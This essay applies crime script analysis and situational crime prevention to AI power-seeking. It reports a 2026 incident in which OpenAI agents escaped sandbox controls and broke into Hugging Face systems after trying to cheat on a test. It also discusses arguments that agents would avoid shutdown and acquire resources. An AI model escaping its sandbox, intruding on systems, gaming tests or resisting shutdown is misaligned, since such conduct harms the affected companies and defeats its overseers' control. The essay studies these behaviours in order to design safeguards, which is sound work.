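# Crime script analysis and situational prevention applied to AI power-seeking

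## AI power-seeking and the study of criminal opportunity

Crime script analysis describes an offence as a sequence, listing the actions, decisions and conditions it requires from preparation to aftermath. It uses a format that the criminologist Derek Cornish proposed in 1994. Situational crime prevention is a companion method that reduces offences by changing the immediate setting, for example through better locks, lighting or record-keeping, rather than the offender's character.

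Criminologists developed both methods to deal with human crimes such as car theft, post office robbery and benefit fraud. The methods might also apply to AI power-seeking, which covers any case in which an AI system gains resources, access or independence beyond what its task and its operators allow. In one such case, in July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

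### Agents, weights and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers turn one into an agent. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out, with revisions as results come back. An AI agent in this sense is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take many actions towards a goal.

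A model consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and the original stays where it was. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching other systems. Developers use one when they test, for example, whether a model can find security holes in software, because an agent doing that work behaves much like an attacker.

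In security engineering, a threat model describes what needs protecting, who or what might harm it, by which route, and which defences stand in the way. A threat model for an AI company might begin with a foreign spy who wants the model weights, or a customer who wants help with a fraud. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes harms that people deliberately bring about with AI as misuse, and cases in which the system itself pursues something its developers did not intend as misalignment. A threat model of power-seeking belongs under misalignment, and it is unusual because the potential attacker is the AI system itself, not a person such as a burglar or spy.

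### Why an agent with an ordinary goal might seek power

An AI agent can seek power even if nobody designed it to want power. According to the instrumental convergence argument, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, some things are useful for almost any final goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, and money, information and computing power help with most projects. If the argument is right, we can expect an agent that is at all good at choosing means to its ends to avoid being switched off and to acquire such resources, even if we don't know what its ends are.

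Tarsney gives the idea a mathematical form. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each strategy open to it yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent has a utility function u and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. The value of reaching a position t is therefore

u(t) = max u(l), over all lotteries l available from t.

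To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function u at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if it is rational to pursue under most such draws. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some others, then u(A) is at least as great as u(B) for every u, because adding options cannot make the best one worse. Extra money or a second set of login credentials will often put an agent in position A.

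Taking the credentials often puts an agent in a better position, but not always. If taking them makes a shutdown more likely, position B, without the credentials, offers some lotteries that position A lacks, and which position is better depends on what the agent values. Tarsney proves more generally that no instrumentally convergent notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face. He concludes that the instrumental convergence argument contains some truth but may predict rather little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and admits that this is a substantive assumption. The limit on the theorem is fairly good news for anyone designing safeguards, since a safeguard that attaches a drawback to the extra resource can change the comparison without changing the agent's goals.

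The main objection is that agents will not always pursue what is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for existential risk needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. He adds that language models grasp moral reasons well enough to avoid crude misreadings of their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older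 OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer. The model said it would not and gave the right reasons.

The distinction is sound, and the strong claim remains unproven. The exchange with GPT-4o carries less weight, because a model's answer to a question about tumours is poor evidence of what an agent does during days of work on a task it cannot finish honestly. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack, it grew out of agents' efforts to cheat on a test. The agents pursued access well past the permitted limits, but they did so for a minor goal, which is not evidence that agents seek world domination. A threat model for a single episode of theft or escape does not depend on the strong claim, however, because it requires only the possibility that some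 agent, in some setting, will exceed its permitted limits.

### From the offender to the opportunity

The dispute over instrumental convergence is about what agents will be inclined to do. For most of the twentieth century, criminologists asked the same question about people, and looked for answers in upbringing, personality, poverty and bad company. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) argues that they confused why some people are more inclined to offend with why offences happen, which also depends on opportunity.

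Clarke came to this view at the Home office, the British interior ministry, where researchers were studying the treatment of young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. The way a training school was run seemed to affect whether a boy ran away or offended again while living there more than his background or character did. The researchers reasoned that if managers could prevent misconduct by changing how a school was run, perhaps others could prevent crime by making similar changes in car parks and shops.

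In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) call opportunity a "root cause" of crime. They argue that no crime can occur without the physical means of committing it, whereas no trait of personality or background is necessary in that way. This does not by itself show that opportunity is an important cause, because a necessary condition can be trivial, as oxygen is for burglary. The stronger support for their claim is evidence that behaviour changes when opportunities do.

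Their most striking evidence concerns suicide, which they treat as comparable to serious crime because people think of it as deeply motivated. In 1958, 5,298 people killed themselves in England and Wales, 2,637 of them with domestic gas, which then contained a lot of carbon monoxide. Changes in how suppliers made gas, and then the arrival of natural gas from the North Sea, removed the carbon monoxide. In 1975, 23 people killed themselves with gas, and the total number of suicides had fallen to 3,693.

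Felson and Clarke stress that people did not switch wholesale to other methods. In their table, suicides by gas fell by 2,614 and total suicides by 1,605, so suicides by other means rose by about a thousand. Some of that rise may be displacement, the criminologists' term for a shift to another time, place, target or method after one has been blocked. Some may reflect whatever was pushing suicide up elsewhere in Europe in those years. Even if the whole rise was displacement, it offset only about two-fifths of the fall in gas suicides, although the people involved had strong motives.

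### Offender, target and guardian

In their routine activity theory of 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a predatory crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Felson and Clarke take the guardian, who is rarely a police officer, to be anyone whose presence would discourage the offence, such as a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker. They note that such people mostly guard things without meaning to.

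The target may be a person or an object. Four properties affect its risk: its value to the offender, its inertia (chiefly weight), its visibility and its accessibility. These properties can change while the number of people inclined to steal stays the same. Burglary rose steeply in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, and Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of the annual rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. More homes also stood empty during the day as more women took full-time jobs.

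These concepts have counterparts in computing. Credentials that an engineer has left in a shared folder are valuable, visible and easy to move. Model weights have some inertia, because a very large file takes time to move and someone may notice the traffic. A monitoring program is a guardian, and so is an accountant who notices that the cloud bill has doubled. Accidental guardians like the accountant are probably scarcer inside a data centre at night than on a residential street, so data centres would have to rely more on guardians designed for the purpose.

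Cohen and Felson took the motivated offender as given and did not speculate about where the motivation came from. Critics have counted this as a weakness in explaining human crime, but it is useful for studying AI. An analyst can leave the argument between Thorstad and Bostrom open, suppose that an agent inclined to overstep will appear sooner or later, and ask what it would find. However, the theory gives no estimate of how often such agents will appear.

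### How offenders decide

Changing the setting works only if offenders respond to the change. Cornish and Clarke's rational choice perspective, developed in the 1980s, offers an account of how they do. In this account, offenders act purposefully to get money, status or excitement, and they weigh the effort, risk and reward. They often decide hastily, and Clarke notes that their time, ability and information limit these decisions. Felson and Clarke add that offenders think much less about eventual punishment than about the chance that someone will stop them on the spot, which is one reason for putting obstacles at the scene.

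Offenders also weigh their options differently from one offence to the next, even within a single legal category. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration. Someone who strips cars for parts may prefer an older model, and someone who has missed the last bus takes whatever is easiest to start. A measure that stops one of these thieves may not stop another. Similarly, an analyst of AI agents has little reason to assume that an agent seeking more computing time for its current task will take the same route as one avoiding a shutdown.

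*The Reasoning Criminal*, the collection in which Cornish and Clarke presented the rational choice perspective, includes studies of novice shoplifters who worry about ethics and robbers who act on impulse or trust to luck. Readers still often mistake the perspective for a theory of cold calculators, and Tilley (2014), reviewing the book, blames this on people who cite it without having read it. Later lists of preventive techniques, which now run to 25, cover excuses and provocations as well as effort, risk and reward.

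This account also includes moral reluctance. Clarke observes that many people would take small items from their employer but few would mug an old lady. Thorstad makes the same observation about his own refusal to rob a bank, and infers that one cannot predict a grab for power from its usefulness alone. Clarke would agree about the bank, but he draws no firm line between criminals and everyone else, and holds that all people have some probability of offending, depending on the circumstances. On that view, scruples are one more deterrent. They vary with the act and the excuses available, and nobody should rely on them as the only safeguard.

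### What counts as an offence when a machine commits it

Much of the AI behaviour that worries developers would not be a crime even if a person did it. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, separates three kinds of conduct by AI agents. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, including safety protocols, whether or not it breaks a formal rule. An example is two agents jointly distorting prices in an online market without breaking any law. Unlawful behaviour violates binding rules such as privacy regulations, contracts or intellectual property law. Criminal behaviour is a narrower category, limited to acts that criminal law forbids, such as fraud and unauthorised intrusion.

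A single episode can pass through all of these categories. An agent that uses a forbidden channel inside its developer's own network may be only deviant. If it then copies customers' personal data, its conduct may be unlawful, and if it breaks into another company's servers, it has done something that would be a crime if a human did it. Campedelli keeps the categories separate because deviance may reveal a weakness before anything worse happens. The distinction suits a method concerned with preparation, because most early steps are likely to be merely deviant.

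The word "offender" needs care for the same reason. Applied to an AI agent, it refers to a role in the analysis, whatever carries the sequence forward, and implies neither guilt nor intent. Campedelli, writing about theories of how people learn crime from one another, warns that human-centred theories of crime presuppose agency, intention and a capacity to learn, and that it is far from settled whether AI systems have anything analogous. Routine activity theory requires much less, only something that acts when a target is within reach and no guardian is near. The rational choice perspective falls between the two because it requires behaviour that changes with effort, risk and reward. Researchers can test whether an agent's behaviour does so without first deciding whether the agent has intentions.

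Criminologists also built the method on more basic assumptions that offenders get tired, act in one place at a time and would rather not be caught. An AI agent may run as hundreds of copies and does not face prison, so it is unclear which parts of the method apply to it.

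## How a crime script is built

The idea of a script comes from research on how people understand stories. If someone tells us a man went to a restaurant, ordered fish and left a small tip, we assume he also sat down, ate the fish and paid for it. In 1977 the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that we fill these gaps from a stored sequence, the restaurant script: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay and leave. They developed the idea while trying to simulate human understanding on a computer.

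Cornish adapted the idea of a script to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). Researchers and police officers often knew a good deal about the theft or assault itself, but much less about how the offender prepared for it or what happened afterwards. An analyst who has to fill in a standard sequence will notice these gaps. Because the early steps of a script make the later ones possible, each step is a potential intervention point, where a measure could stop, slow or reveal the offence.

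### The nine scenes

Cornish calls his template the universal script. It has nine scenes, each with its own purpose. One of his examples is a theft by someone who wants a car only for a day's transport. He took details for it from research on car thieves that Light, Nee and Ingham published in 1993.

In the preparation scene, which often takes place elsewhere, the thief gets a screwdriver and a piece of scaffold tube and chooses companions. In the entry scene they go to a public car park. The pre-condition scene covers anything they have to wait for or arrange before they can begin. In the scene Cornish calls the instrumental pre-condition, they choose a target, rejecting cars with alarms in favour of an older Cortina. Instrumental initiation is their first move against the target, forcing the door lock and getting in. Instrumental actualisation is the remaining work that makes the main action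 possible, here defeating the ignition and steering locks and starting the engine. The main action, called doing, is driving the car away and using it. In the post-condition scene they deal with what they still have from the crime, abandoning the car by the next day. In the exit scene they leave the setting.

Cornish's car theft table has no entries for the pre-condition and exit scenes. *Step 35*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's simplified version for police analysts, fills in both. Its thieves loiter unobtrusively before choosing a car, and they leave the car park before they go joyriding. The universal script puts exit last, but here the joyriding comes after it. Cornish did not expect offenders to go through the scenes in a fixed order.

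Analysts often merge the nine scenes into fewer stages. Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, describes how Tompson and Chainey used four in their study of illegal waste disposal: preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity. In plainer words, these are preparation, enabling steps, completion and aftermath. The table below sorts the nine scenes into these four stages. The example is a fraud by an employee, from a script by Willison and Siponen that appears in *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method* (Dehghanniri and Borrion).

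| Stage | Scene in the universal script | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Joins the organisation in order to defraud it |
| Enabling steps | Entry | Comes in as an authorised member of staff |
| Enabling steps | Pre-condition | Waits for colleagues to leave their offices |
| Enabling steps | Instrumental pre-condition | Gets access to colleagues' computers |
| Enabling steps | Instrumental initiation | Opens the programs |
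| Enabling steps | Instrumental actualisation | Sets up a false customer account |
| Completion | Doing | Authorises fictitious invoices |
| Aftermath | Post-condition | Exits the application |
| Aftermath | Exit | Exits the system |

The short version groups five of the nine scenes under enabling steps. The offender still has obstacles to overcome in these scenes, so an analyst who merges them may overlook some of the chances to intervene.

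Analysts partly choose where completion begins. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing counts breaking into the car and starting it as completing the theft, because we usually think of taking the car as the crime. It treats the joyride as aftermath, even though the drive is the reason the joyrider takes the car.

### Tracks, cast and props

A track is one of several ways of carrying out the same script. The restaurant script, for example, has a fast-food track and a cafeteria track. Cornish classifies crimes at four increasingly specific levels, from the metascript (theft of property) through the protoscript (robbery) and the script (robbery from the person) to the track (subway mugging). The car theft described above is the "transport" track of a script for temporary use, which also has a "performance driving" track.

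Cornish recommends working at the level of the track, which means starting with one instance of one specific crime and grouping it with others only when they share features that matter for prevention. General scripts conceal differences such as the type of vehicle, though they are tempting because a single measure against all car theft would be cheap. In an earlier version of his paper (in Zahm and Cromwell, 1994), Cornish repeats Abelson's question of whether a meal at McDonald's is similar enough to one at the Ritz to belong to the same script.

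For each scene, the analyst records who takes part, what tools or props they use, where they are and what must be true before they can continue. The cast may include people who do not know they are taking part. Cornish's seminar paper in Zahm and Cromwell describes "ringing", in which professional thieves steal a car, hide it, give it a new identity, advertise it and sell it. Each of these five stages has its own script and cast. In the paper's example, Andy steals the car and Chas and Bill hide and disguise it, while Di and Eddie take part only because the thieves have forced or deceived them. A waiter and a customer know roughly the same restaurant script, but a robber has to tell reluctant strangers what to do, such as "open the till", and they may not comply.

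### From accounts to a script

Analysts rarely explain how they made their scripts. Dehghanniri and Borrion searched the literature and found that only 83 of 473 studies gave any details of the process. They pieced together eight stages from these 83. The analyst decides which crime to describe and what the script is for, works out what information it needs, chooses sources, checks and supplements them, extracts the relevant actions, picks a format such as a table or a flowchart, arranges the material, and evaluates the result. None of the studies they reviewed explicitly dealt with evaluation.

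The choice of sources affects every later step, and Cornish had seen it go wrong. He was a consultant when a member of London's Metropolitan Police studied ringing by surveying stolen-car squads throughout the country. The researchers expected to hear about many different methods, but the squads gave rather uniform answers. In the seminar paper in Zahm and Cromwell, Cornish suggests that the questionnaire had cued them. An experienced officer from the Metropolitan squad had designed it, and respondents may have described the sort of case they thought that squad was interested in. The questions also focused mostly on the stages that matter for detection and evidence, such as disguising stolen cars, which are not necessarily the stages at which someone could have prevented the theft.

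Offenders can supply what police records lack, but their accounts have gaps too. Someone who has stolen dozens of cars does much of the work without thinking and may not mention it. Prompting produces a fuller account but risks imposing the interviewer's idea of how the crime goes. Cornish advises interviewers to ask about specific occasions, including those when the offence failed or the offender gave up or changed plans. These are especially useful because they show where the sequence is easily disrupted.

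After collecting the material, the analyst codes it by assigning each action to a category and each category to a scene. The analyst can then merge cases that seem to follow the same track into one script, but merging can introduce errors. Light, Nee and Ingham reported their findings for car thieves as a group, and Cornish could not always tell which methods went with which kind of theft. A script based on such totals might combine one thief's tools with another's targets and describe a theft that nobody committed.

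When cases differ at one scene but agree elsewhere, the script needs a branch. Cornish pictures the scenes as cubes on a rod, with a different method on each face, so that turning the cubes produces different routes to the same result. Two methods for each of the five stages of ringing give 2⁵ = 32 routes, and three methods for each of ten scenes would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Most of these combinations would not work, and experienced offenders settle on a few that do. Analysts don't need to write out every route, but the cubes are a useful reminder of how much room offenders have to switch routes when one is blocked (displacement).

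### A fraud scripted from forum posts

The script in *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) illustrates most of these steps. It describes an online fraud in which offenders pose as someone else, usually with stolen pictures, and charge customers for online sexual encounters. The researchers found no reference to any prosecution, perhaps because victims do not realise what has happened or are too embarrassed to report it, so they had no court files. Instead, they used the lessons that offenders gave one another on Hackforums, a large public forum.

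The researchers searched the titles of discussion threads for words such as "guide" and used a machine learning classifier to remove threads that asked for advice instead of giving it. This left 297 threads, containing 6,519 posts by 2,401 members. One researcher coded the posts, drawing the categories from the material and defining each in a codebook to keep its meaning consistent. The researchers then grouped the actions under the nine scenes of the universal script and revised the framework as new information came up.

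In the preparation scene of their script, offenders learn the techniques from free tutorials, paid e-books or private tuition. They obtain pictures in the entry scene and invent a name and a backstory in the pre-condition scene. Hutchings and Pastrana also note what offenders find difficult in each scene. For example, a website may block an account for using pictures that too many fraudsters have already used. Alternative tracks record how offenders depart from the main sequence.

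The script is detailed and useful, although the template fits a little loosely. Obtaining pictures is "entry" only in a figurative sense, since the offender doesn't enter a physical place. The source is also biased, because a tutorial describes how its author thinks the fraud should go. Forum members complained that some tutorials were misleading, and some advised against sharing the best methods. Hutchings and Pastrana point out that coders could not disagree because there was only one, but a second coder might have produced a different script.

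### Three meanings of "script"

Criminologists after Cornish have objected that the word "script" is ambiguous. It can mean an offender's know-how, an observed sequence of actions, or an analyst's model of what the offence requires, and writers on crime scripts tend to shift between these meanings. The fraud tutorials show how much the three can differ. Each tutorial sets out one person's know-how and doesn't record an actual fraud. The finished script combines material from hundreds of threads, and probably no single offender knows all of it.

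Cornish is partly responsible for the confusion, because he evidently used the word "script" for two different things. He borrowed a theory of what people store in memory but used it mainly to organise evidence about crimes, and he set aside the question of whether minds really contain such structures. In the version in Zahm and Cromwell, he expects the criminologist's script to be more comprehensive than the scripts of the offenders who supplied the information.

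The ambiguity is often harmless for human offenders, because researchers can interview them and compare what they know with what they did. It matters more when the offender is an AI agent, since it is unclear whether anything inside the agent corresponds to a remembered routine. But an observed sequence is a record of actions in order, which can come from a server log as well as from a witness. Biologists have long made such records of animals, which they cannot interview. The analyst's model does not depend on a mind either. It describes what has to be true of the setting before the next action can succeed. For example, a thief has to open a locked car before driving it away, whether the thief is a person or a robot.

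The analyst still has to be careful with verbs. "The agent searched for passwords" attributes a purpose, whereas "the agent opened forty files, three of which contained passwords" reports what happened. A purpose may be the best explanation, particularly if the agent immediately used the passwords, but it needs evidence of its own. The analyst should also distinguish ability from conduct. A test may establish that a model can carry out a step, but this doesn't show that it did so on a given occasion, just as knowing how to open a type of lock doesn't show that a burglar opened one on a given night.

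### Judging the quality of a script

If a script is a model, its quality can be assessed. Hervé Borrion, who co-wrote the eight-stage account, proposed twelve criteria for doing so in 2013: typology, traceability, transparency, consistency, context, completeness, parsimony, precision, uncertainty, usability, ambiguity and accuracy. Dehghanniri explains completeness, parsimony and traceability with examples.

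A complete script includes everything that significantly affects how likely the crime is or how much harm it does. The script for invoice fraud follows only the dishonest employee, so it omits the step in which the organisation confirms new invoices, which Dehghanniri suggests adding. A parsimonious script leaves out whatever does not serve its purpose. The invoice fraud script includes exiting the application, which is superfluous because logging out of the computer normally closes it. That step may be there only because the template has two closing scenes to fill.

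A script is traceable if a reader can connect each item in it to the script's purpose. Dehghanniri asks why the thieves in Cornish's script choose an older Cortina. Perhaps thieves often targeted that model, or perhaps it was easy to steal, and these explanations would call for different responses.

How complete a script is depends heavily on who writes it. Dehghanniri showed 21 people the same short security-camera video of an armed shop robbery and asked each to script it independently. The scripts generally covered the key stages at least in part, but varied widely in how much they included. Together they contained forty kinds of activity. Analysts working from scattered records of a long and complicated offence would probably differ even more.

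Dehghanniri blames the reliance on intuition and recommends a more structured procedure that begins with the purpose of the script. In another of the thesis's experiments, three groups scripted the theft of a bank card, with different information about what their scripts were for. People who knew the purpose tended to select details that seemed relevant to it and ignore others. Stating the purpose may therefore make a script more parsimonious but less complete. A sensible precaution is to have several people script the same case separately and compare the results.

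### Scripts for offences that have not happened

Crime script analysts have so far always had cases to study. Cornish concentrated on routine offences for this reason. In the paper in Zahm and Cromwell, he observes that offenders have to plan a new kind of crime before they can have a script for it, and that established routines are easier to find out about. He also warns that studies of hypothetical offending lack the detail, improvisation and mistakes of real cases.

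There are good reasons to write a script before an offence has ever occurred. If the first offence could do great harm, waiting to learn from it means risking that harm. New offences are also seldom entirely new. Cornish describes an episode from 1993 in which joyriders used a radio scanner to follow police movements and then rammed several police vehicles, one after another, with a Range Rover. Joyriding, police chases and scanners were all familiar, and Cornish thinks it likely that someone had originally bought the scanner as a precaution during other crimes. An analyst who knew about these elements could have combined them beforehand, but could also have come up with many combinations that never occurred. A script written this way can therefore show that a sequence is possible, but not that it is likely.

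An analyst justifies a hypothetical script by justifying its scenes and the connections between them. For each scene, the analyst needs either a past case in which someone did much the same thing or a test that shows it can be done, and should mark any step that rests on conjecture. Each scene must also leave the offender with the tools, access and information that the next one requires. If it does not, the script is missing a scene or the offence is harder than it looked. Security engineers check the stages of a cyber attack in a similar way.

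A crime script should also include failed attempts. In earlier work on identity theft, Dehghanniri and Borrion wanted to compare the likely effects of different safeguards, so they represented both the attacks that a safeguard would defeat and those that would succeed despite it. Without the failed attacks, they could not have seen what each safeguard contributed.

Simulated offences are another source of evidence. They are easier to arrange for AI agents than for burglars, because a developer can stage a single scene in a sandbox and run it many times. If the agent succeeds, the developer knows that it can perform that step under those conditions, but not whether it would do so in ordinary use or could link all the steps together. When a real case occurs, the analyst can compare it with the script scene by scene. If a scene is missing or comes in a different place, the script needs revising,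 or the case may belong to a new track.

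## How situational prevention assigns measures to stages

An analyst can go through a crime script one scene at a time and ask what someone could change in each. Situational prevention offers a checklist of 25 techniques, which Cornish and Clarke (2003) sorted into five groups in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*. Three groups make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, and the other two remove provocations and excuses.

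### Five ways to change a setting

Measures that increase effort put obstacles in the offender's way. A thief cannot use a car with a steering column lock, for example, until he breaks the lock. Measures that increase risk make it more likely that someone will notice the offence and step in, as when a convenience store has two clerks instead of one. Situational prevention does not include longer prison sentences, because offenders worry less about punishment than about capture, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* points out they can avoid by being careful.

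Shops reduce the reward of theft by attaching tags that spill ink on a garment if a thief forces them off. The reward of a crime can also be excitement, revenge or the respect of friends. Cleaning off graffiti deprives the person who sprayed it of an audience.

Football grounds reduce provocations by separating rival fans, and cities reduce them by fixing cab fares, which gives drivers and passengers less to argue about. Roadside boards that display drivers' speeds remove an excuse, because drivers can no longer claim not to know how fast they were going. The table lists all 25 techniques, with examples mostly from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

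| Aim | Techniques |
|---|---|
| More effort | Harden targets (steering locks); control access (entry phones); screen exits (tickets needed to leave); deflect offenders (street closures); control tools and weapons (limits on selling spray paint to minors) |
| More risk | Extend guardianship (neighbourhood watch); assist natural surveillance (street lighting); reduce anonymity (taxi driver IDs); use place managers (a second shop clerk); strengthen formal surveillance (burglar alarms) |
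| Less reward | Conceal targets (unmarked bullion trucks); remove targets (removable car radios); identify property (cattle branding); disrupt markets (monitoring pawn shops); deny benefits (ink tags) |
| Fewer provocations | Reduce frustration and stress (efficient queues); avoid disputes (fixed cab fares); reduce emotional arousal (bans on racial slurs); neutralise peer pressure (dispersing troublemakers at school); discourage imitation (rapid repair of vandalism) |
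| Fewer excuses | Set rules (rental agreements); post instructions ("No Parking"); alert conscience (speed display boards); assist compliance (litter bins); control drugs and alcohol (breathalysers in pubs) |

The groups overlap. For example, the Center lists disabling stolen phones under the control of tools, but doing so also takes away the reward for a thief who wanted to sell the phone. An analyst can use the list without deciding which group a measure belongs in, because the list's main purpose is to suggest measures that might otherwise be overlooked.

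### A prevention plan for car theft

Cornish saw the script as a way to place these techniques systematically. People who designed preventive measures tended to concentrate on a few promising points, such as the choice of target. If they match their measures to the scenes of a full script, they can see which scenes have none, and they may find new uses for measures they already have.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing does this for joyriding. The table pairs most of its suggested responses with the aims they serve.

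| Scene | Possible measures | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Control sales of duplicate keys and hand scanners | More effort |
| Entering the car park | Barriers, attendants, few entrances | More effort and risk |
| Waiting for a chance | Cameras or regular patrols | More risk |
| Choosing a car | Visible protection on tempting cars | More effort |
| Breaking in and starting the engine | Immobilisers; alarms, cameras and clearer views of the car park | More effort and risk |
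| Leaving the car park | Attendants or exit barriers | More effort and risk |
| Using and abandoning the car | Tracking devices; surveillance of dumping sites | More risk |

Some scenes are better places to intervene than others. Controls on duplicate keys may help in the preparation scene, but a joyrider can also use a screwdriver, whose sale nobody could reasonably restrict. A barrier at the entrance acts before the thief has damaged anything, but it also slows down every honest driver. Tracking comes too late to prevent the theft, though it may shorten the joyride and help the owner recover the car.

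A thief who gets past one measure may still fail at the next. Cornish calls the cumulative effect of measures at different points "in-depth" prevention. He also notes that some criminal offences apply to particular scenes. For example, the offence of "going equipped" (carrying tools for a theft) lets the police act during preparation, and the law on conspiracy covers planning.

A prevention plan will work only if the analyst has identified the right script. Surveillance of sites where thieves dump stolen cars may catch joyriders, but it will miss a thief who exports cars, because he doesn't dump them. Analysts therefore need to know an offender's motive, even though they don't try to change it.

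Every measure in the plan raises effort or risk. None addresses provocations or excuses, because the plan assumes the joyrider has already decided to take a car. In the late 1990s the psychologist Richard Wortley questioned whether people planning crime prevention should assume this so generally.

### Whether settings create the urge to offend

Wortley had studied prisons and pubs, and noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment provoked violence in both. He argued that the immediate setting can supply the motive for an offence as well as the opportunity. He called the features that supply the motive "precipitators" and distinguished four kinds. Prompts are cues that bring an offence to mind, such as an open window. Pressures come from other people, as when a boss tells an employee to falsify the accounts. Permissibility covers whatever weakens moral restraint, including the belief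 that everyone else is taking bribes. Provocations, such as noise, crowding or a machine that keeps failing, cause stress or anger.

In Wortley's model, precipitators first make a person ready to offend. The person then considers the drawbacks and benefits, and opportunity determines whether the offence goes ahead. Controlling the precipitators may keep the person from ever thinking of offending. Wortley also warned that conspicuous locks, security screens and dictatorial notices can backfire by angering people or challenging a committed offender to try harder. He proposed 16 techniques for controlling precipitators, to match the 16 that Clarke listed at the time for reducing opportunities.

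Cornish and Clarke agreed with Wortley that precipitators exist and that many of his techniques are useful. They disagreed with him about how much crime can be explained by precipitators, and used three simplified types of offender to make their case.

The antisocial predator has decided to offend before arriving at the scene, has few scruples and looks for settings that suit the crime. Early work on situational prevention mostly concerned this type of offender, because it dealt with burglary, robbery and car theft. Cornish and Clarke think only measures that affect effort, risk or reward have much chance of stopping a predator.

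The mundane offender is a basically law-abiding person who sometimes speeds, pads an expense claim or pretends to forget to return library books. Such people have consciences, so their readiness to offend is provisional, and a clear rule or a timely reminder may stop them at the last moment. Measures that remove excuses target these offenders. They do little to stop predators, who commit the same minor offences without feeling they need an excuse.

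The provoked offender had no intention of offending until something in the setting provoked or pressured him. The obvious remedy is to remove that provocation or pressure. Cornish and Clarke doubt, however, that a setting often creates a motive from nothing, and they think provocations mostly affect people who are already primed to react. An aggressive remark that means little to a therapist may start a fight with a gang member whose reputation is at stake. They add that provocations matter most when they threaten life or something central to a person's way of living, when they occur repeatedly, or when the person cannot get away from them. A prison meets several of these conditions, which is perhaps why Wortley found the effects of provocation so clearly there.

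Evidence from a particular setting can be hard to interpret. If a rowdy bar has many fights, the rowdiness may be provoking them, or the bar may attract people who like fighting. Cornish and Clarke suggest looking at how the fights start, who starts them and whether there are different kinds. A single feature may also affect people differently. Without a speed display board, one driver may forget the limit, while another may think the police aren't watching the road.

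Cornish and Clarke give opportunity priority over precipitators partly because no crime can happen without opportunity, whereas many crimes need no precipitator. But a necessary condition can still be trivial, an objection that also applies to Felson and Clarke's similar argument. Cornish and Clarke also admit that they don't know how many offenders are precipitated into crime or how much crime those offenders commit, so they have not shown that precipitators are a minor influence.

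Their practical argument is stronger. A lock that stops a determined thief will also stop a hesitant one, while a notice that says "shoplifting is stealing" can work only on people with a conscience. Planning for the predator is therefore safer when preventers don't know who the offender will be. Wortley's warning still matters where the controls cause the frustration, and a planner who thinks only of predators may well overlook this.

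The 25 techniques are a compromise between the two positions. Clarke's 1997 list already had a group for removing excuses, and Cornish and Clarke put most of Wortley's ideas about permissibility there. They added a group for reducing provocations, which also included many of his measures against prompts and pressures. They did not assign techniques to the three types of offender, because situational prevention normally deals with unidentified offenders.

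### Evidence from car immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the car by hot-wiring it. It is difficult to measure how much theft this prevents, because cars with better security tend to be newer, and a car's age affects its risk of theft regardless of its security devices. Manufacturers also added other security features in the same years that they introduced immobilisers.

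Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, avoided much of this difficulty by treating a change in the law as a natural experiment. From October 1998 the European Union required an immobiliser in every new passenger car, so whether a car had one depended mainly on when it was built rather than on how much its owner worried about theft. The researchers analysed Dutch records of thefts and registered cars for 24 models between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard on different models at different times from 1995 to 1998, which allowed the researchers to separate its effect from those of a car's age, its model and the general level of theft in a given year.

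The immobiliser reduced the risk of theft by an estimated 72 percent for the cars that had it. Once protected cars were on the market, older cars without the device had a theft rate about 26 percent higher than expected, which suggests that some thieves had switched targets, though this estimate was not very precise. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports an overall reduction in car theft of 40 percent after allowing for displacement. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros in all.

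Thieves also changed their methods. Since they now needed the key, some took keys from car showrooms, from jackets in restaurants or from owners' homes. About ten years after the device came in, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. This required preparation and technical knowledge that an occasional joyrider was unlikely to have. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles instead, since motorcycle theft fell throughout the period.

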